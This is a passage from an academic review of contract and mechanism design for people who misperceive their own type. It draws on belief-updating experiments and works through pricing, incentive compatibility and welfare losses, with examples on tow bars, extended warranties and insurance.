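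The wording of the question also matters. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) told participants about a firm that was either good or bad. Its monthly share price growth varied randomly around an average of 100 if it was good and 0 if it was bad. After seeing one month's growth, participants stated the probability that the firm was good, and in another part of the experiment they forecast the next month's growth. With these averages, the two answers should match, so anyone who thinks the firm has a 57% chance of being good should forecast growth of 57.

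Yet participants under-reacted in 61% of the probability answers and over-reacted in 24%, while they under-reacted in 40% of the forecasts and over-reacted in 53%. They seem to have used different shortcuts for each question. For example, if growth was 80 in a month when random variation was large, the correct forecast was 57. In 21% of the forecasts, participants answered as if they were certain of the firm's type, which here means forecasting 100. In another 12%, they repeated the growth they had just seen, here 80. These shortcuts were rare when the question was about the firm's type, where 30% of answers repeated the prior.

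Showing participants their own probability answers while they made the forecasts hardly changed the gap, so the difficulty was not in the calculation. The gap disappeared when Fan and colleagues reworded the forecast question so that it no longer resembled the numbers shown. They conclude that people use whichever available number looks most like the answer they have to give. A dealer who asks "Are you the kind of person who tows?" may therefore get a different perceived type from one who asks "How often will you tow next year?", even if the customer has the same evidence for both.

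### What an average reaction conceals

Most of these experiments measure how far the average belief moves for given evidence, which describes the average perception among people with the same θ. Designing a contract also requires the content e(π), which is the average θ among people with the same perception π. The two averages can give quite different impressions of how people react to information.

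Suppose that 30% of customers ignore their evidence and stay at the average type μ, while the other 70% use it perfectly. On average, beliefs move 70% as far as they should, as if everyone were a conservative with α = 0.7. But customers who perceive a type other than μ are right, and those who perceive μ have types that average μ, so e(π) = π everywhere and the perception rule is unbiased. With true conservatives, e(π) would be μ + (π − μ)/0.7. In the firm experiment, 30% of the answers repeated the prior, so estimating α from an experiment's average response could in practice mistake such a mixture for conservatism.

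The same problem arises when people perceive signal strength with noise. A person who correctly adjusts a noisy estimate will over-react to weak signals and under-react to strong ones, but the signals she perceives as having a given strength have that strength on average. She is often wrong but unbiased, like the buyer who can tell only which half of the range she is in.

The card experiment gives some evidence that people do not adjust by quite the right amount. Across its sixteen signal strengths, the true average is 0.97, but the fitted curve averages 0.78. Ideal Bayesians who knew the mix of signals would have matched the true average, but the participants didn't know the mix and may have had good reason to expect weaker signals. The measured insensitivity is probably part bias and part noise, and a designer who treats all of it as bias will overestimate how predictably people go wrong.

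People also differ in which errors they make, and a single average curve would hide most of these differences. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, asked participants for whole distributions of beliefs, which makes it possible to distinguish biases that look alike in a single number. Every bias in the model appeared in some participants, and certain biases tended to occur together. Many of the differences between participants came from optimism, pessimism, and mistakes about sequences, such as expecting a streak to continue or to end.

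### Evidence about oneself

A worker may care much more about whether she is good at her job than about which bag a chip came from. In *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), Markus Möbius, Muriel Niederle, Paul Niehaus and Tanya Rosenblat gave 656 students an IQ test and tracked their beliefs about whether they had scored in the top half. Each student received four signals, each of which was right 75% of the time.

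The students gave roughly full weight to their priors but revised their beliefs only about a third as much as Bayes' rule required. A student who started at 50% and received one good signal should have moved to 75%, but at that rate she would reach only 59%. They also reacted more to good signals than to bad ones, so a good and a bad signal that should have cancelled left them slightly more confident than before. Both biases were much weaker in a placebo version of the task that had nothing to do with their own ability.

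For a signal that is right 75% of the time, the curve from the card experiment implies a weight of 0.86, far above a third. Uncertainty about signal strength therefore can't explain most of this conservatism. The placebo suggests that much of it comes from people protecting their self-image. If so, the bias should be worse for a worker's talent than for her chance of buying a caravan.

The evidence for conservatism is stronger than the evidence that people react more to good news than to bad. Psychologists almost all report this asymmetry, but Benjamin calls the evidence from experimental economics "muddy" and is unsure when, or whether, it occurs. The distinction matters because symmetric conservatism preserves people's initial opinions, while asymmetry pushes them upwards as feedback accumulates.

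Outside the laboratory, *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects* (Andreas Mueller, Johannes Spinnewijn and Giorgio Topa, 2021) compares job seekers' stated chances of finding work with whether they later found it. Job seekers' beliefs predict who finds a job, so they have private information, as the theory of screening assumes. But these beliefs vary less between people than their actual chances do, and individuals do not lower them as they remain unemployed, so the long-term unemployed end up the most over-optimistic.

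For the reasons given above, noise alone could explain why beliefs differ too little between people. It can't explain the optimism of the long-term unemployed. They know how long they have been out of work, so if they used that information properly, their beliefs would be right on average at every duration. They also under-react to fairly weak evidence, another month without an offer, whereas people in the card experiments over-reacted to weak evidence. Either the job seekers do not regard a month without an offer as evidence about themselves, or they don't want to. Because their errors do not average out to zero, a model of them would need a prior that is too high as well as an α below 1.

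### When a constant α is a fair approximation

The linear rule is surprisingly accurate for strong evidence about a question with two answers. In the table for the card experiment, α stays between 0.83 and 0.92 for correct beliefs from 0.70 to 0.95, while c falls from 0.92 to 0.68. A theorist who used α = 0.85 throughout that range would mispredict beliefs by less than 2 percentage points. For many small pieces of evidence, or for evidence about a person's own ability, α should be considerably lower.

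α should often be above 1 when the evidence is weak, when news contradicts a strong expectation, or when the type can take many values. The same may be true when people forecast an outcome instead of judging which state they are in. An α above 1 reverses what a seller can infer from customers' choices. Suppose the average type is 0.5 and a group of customers perceive 0.7. If they are conservative, with α = 0.8, their average true type is 0.75 and they undervalue the good. If they over-react, with α = 1.25, their average true type is 0.66, and at a price of 0.68 they would all buy and lose 0.02 each on average.

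## Which contracts are incentive compatible when the type is misperceived

Suppose the car dealer wants to sell tow bars to exactly the customers with at least a 60% chance of needing one. The price that achieves this depends on how customers perceive their chances. If they judge and use their chances accurately, he posts a price of 0.60. If they are conservative, with α = 1/2 and an average type of 1/2, a customer at 0.60 perceives 0.55, so he posts 0.55. If they perceive the square root of their type, he posts 0.77, and if they follow the Prelec curve, he posts 0.52.

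The designer therefore has to work out separately which menus lead people to choose the option meant for their perceived type and which outcomes it can attach to their true types. These two questions have the same answer for customers who perceive their types accurately.

When people misperceive their type, the incentive-compatible contracts are those that satisfy Myerson's conditions with the perceived type π in place of the true type θ. A designer can check these conditions without knowing the perception rule. A menu that is incentive compatible for accurate customers remains so for biased ones, although a biased customer may choose a different option than an accurate customer of the same true type.

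### From perceived types to true types

Let x(θ) be the quality that a person of true type θ ends up with. She takes the option for her perceived type, so x(θ) = q(π(θ)). If the perception rule π is strictly increasing, it preserves the order of types, so x is non-decreasing whenever q is. The designer can therefore still achieve any non-decreasing x under conservatism or probability weighting, just as with customers who perceive their types accurately.

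They do change the payments. As the true type rises by a small amount ds, the perceived type rises by π′(s)ds, where π′ is the slope of the perception rule. Substituting this into Myerson's formula gives

t(θ) = π(θ)x(θ) − ∫π′(s)x(s)ds − U₀,

where the integral runs from 0 to θ and U₀ is the surplus that the lowest type thinks she gets. The first term is what the person thinks her option is worth. The integral is her information rent, again as she perceives it. It now grows at the rate π′x instead of x, because a person is tempted by a lower type's option only to the extent that she thinks she values it more than that type does.

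Under conservatism the slope is α everywhere, so every rent is multiplied by α. Inverse-S weighting makes rents grow more slowly in the middle of the range and faster near the ends. Suppose the dealer sells to everyone with a true type above 0.5. On the Prelec curve he charges 0.45, and a customer with a 90% chance perceives a rent of 0.34, compared with 0.40 for an accurate customer. As the chance goes from 90% to 100%, however, the perceived rent rises by 0.21 instead of 0.10.

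These results depend on the rule being strictly increasing. If a buyer can tell only which half of the range she is in, she perceives her type as either 1/4 or 3/4. The designer then cannot vary quality within either half, but he also has no incentive constraints to satisfy for perceived types between 1/4 and 3/4. A seller with a costless good charges 3/4, sells to the upper half and earns 3/8, leaving buyers no perceived rent. If the rule is random, two people with the same true type may choose different options, and the designer controls only the average quality that each true type receives.

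### The best single price

To find the most profitable contract, the seller adds up the payments of all types. Giving a unit of quality to type θ lets him charge π(θ) for it, but it also raises the rent of everyone above θ by π′(θ). If F(θ) is the share of customers with types below θ and f(θ) is the density of customers at θ, the marginal revenue from serving type θ is

π(θ) − π′(θ)(1 − F(θ))/f(θ).

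When types are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, this becomes π(θ) − π′(θ)(1 − θ). If the good costs nothing to produce, the seller serves every type for which this expression is positive.

For a conservative buyer with α = 1/2, the perceived type is θ/2 + 1/4 and its slope is 1/2, so marginal revenue is θ − 1/4. The seller serves every type above 1/4. A buyer of type 1/4 perceives 3/8, so the price is 3/8. For a buyer who perceives √θ, marginal revenue is (3θ − 1)/(2√θ), which is positive when θ is above 1/3, so the price is √(1/3), or about 0.577. The table adds a buyer who follows the Prelec curve.

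| Perception rule | Best price | Lowest true type that buys | Revenue per potential buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Conservative, α = 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.281 |
| Square root | 0.577 | 0.33 | 0.385 |
| Prelec curve | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.233 |

Conservatism helps the seller even though he charges less. Because perceived types are close together, a small price cut brings in many more customers. As conservatism strengthens and α falls, the price, (1 + α)/4, falls too, until at α = 1/3 it is 1/3 and everyone buys. If α falls further, the seller can raise the price again without losing anyone, because even the lowest types think they are nearly average. As α approaches 0, the price and the revenue both approach 1/2, the whole value of the good.

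Inverse-S weighting, by contrast, costs this seller money. Customers who are unlikely to need the tow bar overvalue it, but they would still pay too little for him to want to sell to them. The customers he does want have a middling or high chance of needing it, and they undervalue it. If every customer had only a 10% chance, the weighting would help him, because he could charge 0.18 instead of 0.10.

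### A menu of qualities

Suppose the seller can offer different qualities and that quality q costs him q²/2. He raises each type's quality until the marginal cost, q, equals marginal revenue. Accurate buyers with types above 1/2 get quality 2θ − 1, and the seller's profit is 1/12 per potential buyer. Conservative buyers with α = 1/2 get quality θ − 1/4 if their type is above 1/4, and the profit is 9/128 per potential buyer, about 16% less.

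Accurate buyers pay q/2 + q²/4 for quality q, and conservative ones pay 3q/8 + q²/4. The seller responds to conservatism by lowering the price by 1/8 per unit of quality. He then sells to three quarters of potential buyers instead of half, but the best quality anyone buys falls from 1 to 3/4.

Conservatism raises profit from the costless good but lowers it when quality varies, because the seller then depends more on enthusiasts. An accurate buyer of type 1 pays 0.75 for a product that costs 0.50 to provide. A conservative buyer of the same type thinks her type is only 3/4, and the seller's margin on her falls from 0.25 to 0.14. The extra customers at the bottom of the range buy low-quality products, and the profit from them doesn't make up for this loss.

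The perceived types of these conservative buyers are spread evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. Balzer and Young point out that unbiased buyers with imperfect information could have the same spread of perceived types. The seller would then offer them the same menu and earn the same 9/128. As long as perceptions don't respond to the contract, a seller who wants only profit doesn't need to know whether buyers are biased, because he can estimate demand from past sales.

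### Selling the firm and managing the process

A designer who wants to maximise total surplus has to take bias into account. Suppose a public agency provides a service of quality q at cost C(q), and wants each person to have the quality at which her true value, θq, exceeds the cost by the most. The textbook solution is "selling the firm to the agent", named after an owner who sells a business to its manager, who then bears all the costs and keeps all the returns. Here the agency charges C(q) for quality q and lets people choose. A person who perceives her type accurately picks the q that maximises θq − C(q), which is the total surplus.

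This also works for people with unbiased perceptions, who choose as well as anyone could with their information. It generally fails when perceptions are biased. If C(q) = q²/2, conservative people with α = 1/2 choose q = π = θ/2 + 1/4, which is too much for those below the average type and too little for those above it.

Balzer and Young prove that for every biased rule there is some cost function that makes selling the firm inefficient. Selling the firm may still be efficient under other cost functions. For example, if every unit cost 1/2, the same conservative people would take full quality when their perceived type was above 1/2 and nothing otherwise. They would all choose correctly, because conservatism never moves anyone's perceived type across the average.

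Balzer and Young call the alternative "managing the process". The agency sets quality by the content of each perception, choosing the q that maximises e(π)q − C(q), and then sets the payment formula so that people are willing to take that quality. For the conservative people above, e(π) = 2π − 1/2, so someone who perceives 0.6 should get quality 0.7. The agency can do this by charging q/4 + q²/4 instead of the cost, q²/2. It then charges more than cost for each extra unit of quality below 1/2 and less than cost for each extra unit above 1/2. This discourages people who overrate their need and encourages those who underrate it, without anyone having to learn they were wrong.

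With a single good, managing the process just means changing the price. In one of Balzer and Young's examples, the good costs 1/4 to produce and people perceive the square root of their type. At a price of 1/4, everyone with a true type above 1/16 buys, but only those with a true type of at least 1/4 should. A price of 1/2 limits buyers to those types.

### Hype and the limit on managing the process

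Balzer and Young show that the agency can achieve the efficient outcome under every cost function only if e(π), the average true type of people who perceive their type as π, never falls as π rises. If people with a higher perceived type have a lower true type on average, the agency would like to give them less quality, but no incentive-compatible menu can do this.

Conservatism and probability weighting never cause this problem when everyone follows the same strictly increasing rule. Balzer and Young give hype as an example of a rule that does cause it. With probability h, a buyer gives in to hype and thinks her type is 1, whatever it really is. Otherwise, she perceives her type correctly. If true types are spread evenly, people who perceive 0.9 have an average type of 0.9, but those who perceive 1 have an average type of only 1/2.

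With costs of q²/2, the agency would therefore like to give quality 0.9 to the first group and 0.5 to the second. Its best option is to treat everyone whose perceived type is above 1/(1 + √h) alike, which economists call ironing. If h = 1/4, the agency sells at cost but caps quality at 2/3. Half of the people who hit the cap have high types, averaging 5/6, and the other half have fallen for hype and average 1/2. Their overall average is 2/3, so the cap is efficient for the group as a whole.

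A profit-seeking seller has no such difficulty, because he sets his price based on what people perceive. If the good costs nothing to produce, he earns p[h + (1 − h)(1 − p)] by charging p. His best price is 1/(2(1 − h)) when h, the frequency of hype, is at most 1/2, and 1 when h is larger. When h = 1/4, he charges 2/3 and earns 1/3.

Selecting people by their confidence can also make e(π) fall. In an experiment reported in *Contracts for Agents with Biased Beliefs* (Sautmann 2011), participants took a ten-question trivia quiz and guessed their scores. Sautmann then made the most overconfident quarter and the most underconfident quarter the workers. The overconfident group guessed 5.7 on average but had scored 4.3, while the underconfident group guessed 4.1 but had scored 6.4. An employer who assigned harder work to the group with higher guesses would have given it to the less able group.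 This reversal comes from how Sautmann formed the groups and might not appear among all participants. But a job that attracts people because they overrate themselves could select applicants similarly.

### People accept a contract on perceived terms

Someone who can walk away compares the contract with her alternatives using π. The designer therefore has to make U₀, the lowest type's perceived surplus, at least zero, but people who accept the contract may still lose from it. When the agency manages the process for conservative people, everyone accepts, yet those with true types below 1/3 pay more than the service is worth to them. The agency could prevent these losses by refunding 1/48 to everyone. An equal refund doesn't affect which option people choose, and the payments the agency collects would still cover its costs.

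Sautmann derives the same effect for employment. A worker accepts a job if the pay he expects, given his own view of his ability, matches what he could get elsewhere. An employer can therefore pay an overconfident worker less than his alternative is worth, but has to pay an underconfident one more. In her experiment, workers' chances of success depended on their quiz scores in some rounds and on computer-assigned numbers in others, so that in the latter workers had accurate information about their group. Employers' offers to overconfident workers, relative to those to underconfident ones, were about 21 points lower in the quiz rounds, or 16% of the average expected wage.

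Perceived terms matter less if the misperception wears off before the deal is final. Kőszegi describes a model by Yuval Salant and Ron Siegel in which a seller can temporarily change how buyers value his products, for example with a salient comparison price. Buyers can return the product once the effect fades, so they must also be willing to keep it on its true terms. If buyers who perceive √θ could return the costless good after learning its true value, only those with true types above the price would keep it, and the seller would go back to charging 1/2 instead of 0.577.

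### How much the designer has to know

The calculations so far assume that the designer knows the perception rule. Kőszegi finds this plausible for a firm that analyses data on many customers, each of whom has only her own experience. A seller who sets a single price loses little if he gets the rule wrong. If he wrongly assumes that customers are accurate and therefore charges 1/2, he earns 11% less than he could from the conservative buyers in the table, 7% less from those on the Prelec curve and 3% less from those who perceive the square root.

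A seller loses more from misjudging buyers' perceptions when he offers a menu. If he offers conservative buyers the menu meant for accurate ones, he earns 5/96 instead of 9/128, a loss of 26%. He could correct this mistake by observing what people buy. The agency that manages the process has a harder task, because it can infer perceptions from sales but not e(π). It would need to find out how much people benefited from the service, or how often those who bought tow bars went on to buy caravans.

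Another problem is that customers may learn from the offer. Someone who knows that the dealer has years of data could take an oddly high price for "people like you" as a sign that she is more likely to need the product than she thought. Kőszegi notes that models of this kind rule out such inferences. Sautmann tried to limit them by having each employer face a group of workers without knowing which worker they were dealing with. Her workers still learned from their results. Over the rounds, overconfident workers became more demanding about pay and underconfident workers became less demanding. Her employers knew the scores and guesses of everyone in their group. They adjusted the level of pay but mostly failed to adjust how it varied with results, which the most profitable contract would have required.

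### When people differ in their bias

If people follow different perception rules, no menu can separate two people who have the same perceived type. As Kőszegi points out, they have the same beliefs and preferences, so they make the same choices even if only one of them is right about their type. The designer can only set terms for the average of the two.

People who misperceive their risk can hurt those who judge it correctly. Kőszegi describes a model of competitive insurance by Alvaro Sandroni and Francesco Squintani in which some high-risk people believe they are low-risk. Suppose that low-risk people have a 5% chance of losing $1,000 and high-risk people have a 20% chance. If everyone judged their risk correctly, full cover for a low-risk person would cost an insurer $50 on average. If a fifth of those who think they are low-risk are mistaken, the average cost of covering someone in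 that group rises to $80. Everyone in the group thinks $80 is too much for a 5% risk, so they may buy little insurance or none.

A menu of contracts can separate people with different perceived types, even when they differ only in their bias. In *Consumer optimism and price discrimination* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2008), customers are optimistic about their future preferences to varying degrees, and a monopolist designs a menu to sort them by their optimism. Kőszegi illustrates the idea with law students who are all equally likely to end up in the non-profit sector but overestimate this chance to different extents. The law school can offer loans that are cheaper for students who enter that sector and more expensive for those who become corporate lawyers, which makes each loan partly a bet on the student's career.

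Suppose that every student really has a 50% chance of going into non-profit work. A bet that pays a student $1,000 if she does and costs her $2,000 otherwise earns the school $500 on average. A student who thinks her chance is 90% expects to gain $700 from the bet. One who thinks it is 55% expects to lose $350 and refuses. The school could get her to accept by lowering the $2,000 to $1,200, and would still earn $100 on average. But the more optimistic student would expect to gain $780 from this new bet and would switch to it unless the school improved the terms of her original one. The school has to pay her this information rent, which comes entirely from her false belief, just as it would if the belief were true.

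The best menu therefore offers an ordinary loan to students who are only slightly optimistic and substantial bets to those who are much more optimistic. Small bets would earn little and make the large ones less profitable. *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) studies a related problem in which people differ in how well they foresee changes in their preferences. Those who foresee them well enough get a contract that commits them to their original plan, while the more naive get one that in effect penalises them for changing their minds.

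*Contracting with Type-Dependent Naïveté* (Foschi, 2016) studies agents who misjudge their productivity by an amount that depends on their true productivity. A principal who learns what an agent believes can infer something about the agent's true productivity, much as the agency does using e(π). The principal has to choose between exploiting the most naive agents and offering an efficient contract to the most common type.

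### When payoffs are not linear

The payment formula also relies on the person's payoff being linear in both quality and type. Linearity in quality fails if the quality q is the chance of getting the good and the buyer distorts that chance. *Revenue Maximization with an Uncertainty-Averse Buyer* (Chawla, Goldner and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who knows exactly how much she values the good but treats a chance q of getting it as smaller than q. Her weighting curve is convex, so she is a pessimist as defined earlier. The paper shows that a single price is then no longer always best, because the seller can sometimes earn more by also offering lotteries.

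For example, suppose a good costs the seller nothing to produce, and half of the buyers value it at 1 and half at 2. If buyers don't distort probabilities, the seller can earn at most 1 per buyer. Now suppose they give a probability q the weight q². The seller offers the low types a half chance of getting the good, at a price of 1 that they pay only if they get it. A high type who took this offer would gain 1 if she won, but she values a half chance of that gain at only 1/4. The seller can therefore charge her 1.75 for getting the good for certain, compared with 1.50 if she weighted the chance correctly. His revenue per buyer rises from 1 to 1.125 because the high types undervalue the low types' lottery, so he can leave them less rent. If buyers were extremely pessimistic, he could extract nearly the full average value of 1.5.

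Chawla and colleagues find that the buyer types' chances of getting the good still determine the payments, but no longer linearly, so they have no general formula for the best menu. To design that menu, the seller would also need to know the buyer's exact weighting curve. They therefore study a single price, and prove that it earns at least a fixed fraction of the maximum unless the buyer gives almost no weight to any probability short of near-certainty. None of the weighting curves estimated in experiments comes close to that extreme. But the proof applies only to convex curves, so it doesn't cover a buyer with an inverse-S curve, who would overvalue some lotteries.

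A single number, π, can stand for everything the buyer believes about her value only because the model is linear in the type. Grubb's *Selling to Overconfident Consumers* studies customers who overestimate how precisely they can predict their future use of a service, such as a phone plan. Suppose a customer is sure she will use 400 minutes a month but is actually equally likely to use 200 or 600. Her estimate is right on average, so in a linear model she would make no mistake. But if a plan includes 500 minutes and charges 40 cents for each additional minute, she expects to pay nothing extra and actually pays an average of $20 extra. Grubb shows that firms will offer plans of this shape, with some units free at the margin and a positive price beyond them, even under perfect competition.

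In auctions, a bidder's beliefs about her rivals can also depend on the rules. *Selling to Wishful Thinkers* (Chan and Kovach, 2023) models bidders who know their own value but overestimate the probability of whatever would suit them, such as a rival who hardly wants the object. If the winner pays her own bid, they bid too little because they expect weak competition. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, they bid their true value, since this is best whatever they believe about the others. The two auctions would bring in the same average revenue if bidders were accurate, but they don't with wishful thinkers, so knowing who wins the object is no longer enough to determine the seller's revenue.

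## How large the welfare losses are and who bears them

Misjudging one's own type is often harmless. A customer who perceives her 10% chance of needing a tow bar as 18% mistakenly buys one at a price of 0.15. But she chooses correctly at 0.05, where she buys, and at 0.50, where she refuses. The welfare loss from an error therefore depends on the menu as well as on the size of the error.

### The cost of a single error

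Suppose a person of true type θ faces a fixed, incentive-compatible menu and takes the option meant for π. She gets θq(π) − t(π) instead of the surplus U(θ) that she would have kept by choosing correctly. Substituting the payment formula into both and subtracting gives

loss = (π − θ)q(π) − ∫q(s)ds = ∫(s − θ)dq(s),

where both integrals run from θ to π, and dq(s) is the extra quality that the menu offers as the perceived type rises past s. The second step is integration by parts.

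The formula is easier to understand if the menu is treated as a list of small units of quality, each with its own price. The unit that type s is just willing to add must cost s. A person who overrates herself should stop at the units priced θ but continues to those priced π, losing s − θ on each extra unit priced s. A person who underrates herself misses the units priced between π and θ and forgoes θ − s on each. Both make the right decision about units priced outside that gap, so those units don't add to the loss.

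Gossner and Steiner (2018), in *On the Cost of Misperception*, derive the same formula for someone who misperceives a probability and then faces a decision drawn at random. In the notation used here, that person's average loss is ∫v″(s)(s − θ)ds, where v(s) is the average payoff of someone who correctly perceives a probability of s. For a menu, v is the surplus U, whose derivative is q, so v″(s)ds is dq(s).

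A graph of payoffs against the true type illustrates their proof. The payoff from any single option is a straight line, and U is the curve that runs along the top of all these lines. The line for π's option touches the curve at π. If type θ takes that option, the loss is the gap between the line and the curve at θ. The gap is zero if the curve is straight between θ and π, which means the same option is best for both types. Where the curve bends, two options tie. Gossner and Steiner interpret v″ as a measure of how often such ties occur and how much is at stake in them.

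With a posted price p, quality jumps from 0 to 1 at p. The loss is the distance between p and θ if p lies between θ and π, and zero otherwise. If a dealer knew that a customer perceived 0.18 instead of the true 0.10, he could charge her just under 0.18, and she would lose almost the full error of 0.08.

On a smooth schedule with q(s) = s, the loss is (π − θ)²/2, so everyone who misperceives her type loses something, but the loss from a small error is very small. The same customer loses only 0.0032, because the units she wrongly buys are worth almost what she pays for them. She would also lose 0.0032 on average if she faced a posted price that was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Usually she would lose nothing, but occasionally she would lose up to 0.08.

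### When the agency charges what quality costs

These individual losses have a simple total when a public agency provides quality q at a cost of q²/2 and sells the firm, charging exactly that cost. People then choose q = π. If types are evenly spread and everyone is accurate, total surplus averages 1/6, its maximum. Balzer and Young show that selling the firm lowers average total surplus by half the mean squared gap between π and e(π), compared with the best the agency could do given people's perceptions.

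For conservative people with α = 1/2, the gap between the perceived and true type is half the distance between θ and the average type. Its mean square is 1/48, so the loss is 1/96, or about 6% of the possible surplus. For people who perceive √θ, the mean square is 1/30 and the loss is 1/60, or 10%. For people whose perceptions follow the Prelec curve, the loss is about 0.003, less than 2%, even though some perceived probabilities are off by 11 percentage points.

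Because the agency only covers its costs, the people who misjudge their types bear the entire loss. Under conservatism, people with the highest and lowest types lose the most, 1/32 each, while people near the average lose almost nothing. Under the square-root rule, people whose true type is 1/4 lose the most, also 1/32 each.

The agency can recover the full 1/6 in both cases by setting quality according to e(π). For the square-root rule, it does so by charging two thirds of q^1.5 instead of q²/2. A person who perceives π then chooses q = π², which is her true type. These corrected prices exceed costs, however, so the agency makes a profit and the people it serves end up worse off than before:

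| Perception rule | People's surplus when the agency charges cost | People's surplus when quality follows e(π) | Agency's profit when quality follows e(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, α = 1/2 | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Square root | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.100 |

Under the square-root rule, the correction cuts people's surplus by more than half, and everyone with a true type below 4/9 who takes any quality pays more than it is worth to them. To stop people from buying too much, the agency has to raise the price of each unit, so people also pay more for the units they should buy. The efficient menu therefore helps people on average only if the agency returns most of its profit, for example as an equal refund to everyone.

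Better prices can recover the conservative person's loss, but not a loss that comes from missing information. The buyer from the first section who can tell only which half of the range she is in perceives 1/4 or 3/4. Her perception is unbiased, so selling the firm is the best the agency can do for her. Total surplus is then 5/32, which is 1/96 below the maximum, the same loss as the conservative person's.

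### When a seller sets the price

A profit-seeking seller will change his price when buyers misperceive their types. The previous section derived the best prices for a good that costs nothing to produce. The table adds how each price affects buyers, judged by their true types.

| Perception rule | Price | Revenue | Buyer surplus | Total surplus | True types that buy and overpay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
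| Accurate | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.375 | none |
| Conservative, α = 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.1875 | 0.469 | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| Square root | 0.577 | 0.385 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.33 to 0.577 |
| Prelec curve | 0.39 | 0.233 | 0.186 | 0.419 | none |

Conservatism benefits both the seller and buyers as a group. One in six conservative purchasers pays more than the good is worth to her, but these losses average only 0.008 per potential buyer. Conservative buyers face a price of 0.375 instead of the usual 0.50. Accurate buyers would have a surplus of 0.195 at the lower price, compared with 0.125 at the usual one. The lower price is therefore worth 0.070 to buyers, about nine times what they lose through their mistakes.

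With the square-root rule, buyers lose from both a higher price and mistaken purchases. The rise in price from 0.50 to 0.577 would cost even accurate buyers 0.036. Mistaken purchases, which make up 37% of all sales, cost another 0.030. More than half of the harm therefore comes from the higher price, which people who never make the mistake also pay if the seller can't tell them from those who do.

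On the Prelec curve, the seller bears the loss. Nobody who buys at a price of 0.39 overpays, because the customers who overestimate their chances don't buy. The only customers who make a mistake are a narrow range of types just above 0.39, who don't buy but would have gained a little by buying.

Total surplus rises in all three cases because more people get the good, which costs nothing to produce. The share who buy rises from 50% to 75% under conservatism, 67% under the square-root rule and 60% under the Prelec curve. A buyer who overpays transfers money to the seller but doesn't reduce total surplus, since she still gets some value from the good.

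This result depends on the seller's market power and, for conservatism, on a low cost of production. If competition or regulation held the price at cost, accurate buyers would choose efficiently, and errors could only reduce total surplus. If the good cost 0.60 to produce, the seller would depend on the buyers who value it most, and conservatism lowers what those buyers are willing to pay. He would sell to 15% of conservative buyers instead of 20% of accurate ones, and total surplus would fall from 0.060 to 0.049.

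The division changes again if the seller offers a range of qualities at a cost of q²/2. His profit is 9/128 (0.070) from conservative buyers and 1/12 (0.083) from accurate ones. Conservative buyers also get a surplus of 9/128, compared with 0.042 for accurate buyers, because he charges them less per unit of quality and serves more of them.

### Extended warranties

The market for extended television warranties gives some idea of how such losses divide in practice. Abito and Salant (2017), in *The Effect of Product Misperception on Economic Outcomes*, used purchase records of almost 20,000 households from an American electronics retailer. One in four television buyers also bought a warranty. On average, these buyers were willing to pay at least $90 to insure against a 7% chance of losing at most $400, an expected loss of no more than $28. The estimated model implies that buyers treated a 5%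 chance of failure as 13% and a 10% chance as 17%. Ordinary risk aversion explained little of what they paid.

Abito and Salant then used the model to predict what would happen if buyers judged failure rates correctly. Sales and profit would each fall by more than 80%. Buyers as a group were losing from warranties and would gain from the change. Better choices at existing prices would contribute more than ten times as much to this gain as the price cuts that followed.

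The split was very different in the square-root example, where the price accounted for more than half of the harm. This is probably because most buyers of the costless good want it and so benefit from a lower price, whereas few customers with accurate beliefs would want a warranty near the current price. For the same reason, the model predicts that forcing warranty prices down to cost would leave buyers' surplus negative, as cheaper warranties would attract more people who shouldn't buy one.

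Misperception probably reduces total surplus in this market too. The retailer's margin is about 46% of the price, so supplying a $90 warranty costs it around $49, far more than the $28 of expected losses the warranty covers. Selling a warranty can therefore waste resources, unlike selling the costless good.

High sales are therefore poor evidence that customers are benefiting. Insurance programmes in developing countries often measure their success by take-up, the share of people who buy. In *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, Harrison and Ng instead estimated the surplus people gained or gave up through their decisions, and found that take-up gave a qualitatively wrong picture of the welfare effects.

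### Ranking perceptions by accuracy

The figures so far depend on particular menus. Balzer and Young call one perception rule more accurate than another if the person is at least as well off with it under every menu, whatever it would cost her to pay attention. This seems to require endless comparisons, but they prove that a single function of the price is enough:

S(x) = ∫F(π)dπ + ∫[π − e(π)]dF(π).

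Both integrals run from x to 1, and F(π) is the share of people whose perceived type is at most π. The first term reflects how much information the perceptions would contain if they were unbiased, and the second corrects for bias. One rule is more accurate than another if its S(x) is no higher at any x.

Rearranging the formula shows that S(x) equals 1 − x minus the buyers' true surplus at a posted price of x. A more accurate rule is therefore one that leaves buyers with at least as much surplus at every posted price. Checking posted prices is enough because any menu is a list of small units, each sold at its own price.

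Among rules of the form θ^c, moving c further from 1 in either direction always reduces accuracy, but an optimist who perceives √θ and a pessimist who perceives θ² cannot be ranked, because which of them does better depends on the price. At a price of 0.10, the optimist's surplus is 0.401 and the pessimist's is 0.382, because the pessimist often refuses a bargain. At a price of 0.50, the optimist gets 0.094 and the pessimist gets 0.104.

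An unbiased perception is better than a biased one if both contain the same information, but Balzer and Young show that it need not be if only the distribution of perceived types is the same. Conservatism with α = 1/2 spreads perceived types evenly between 1/4 and 3/4. So does a rule under which everyone with a type below 1/2 perceives it as 1/4 higher than it is, and everyone above 1/2 perceives it as 1/4 lower. This second rule is unbiased. For example, people who perceive their type as 0.6 have true types of 0.35 and 0.85 in equal numbers, which average 0.6.

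At a price of 0.50, half of each group buys, but different people buy in each. In the conservative group, the buyers are those with types above 0.50, because conservatism never moves anyone's perceived type across the average. Their surplus is 0.125, the same as that of accurate buyers. In the unbiased group, people with types from 0.25 to 0.50 buy at a loss and those from 0.50 to 0.75 stay away, so the surplus is only 0.0625. The conservative group does better because conservatism keeps people in the right order, preserving information that is lost under the unbiased rule.

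A seller sees the same demand from both groups, so he charges both 0.375 and earns 0.281 from each. The conservative buyers keep a surplus of 0.1875 and the unbiased ones 0.141, so we can't tell from sales data alone how much buyers are losing.

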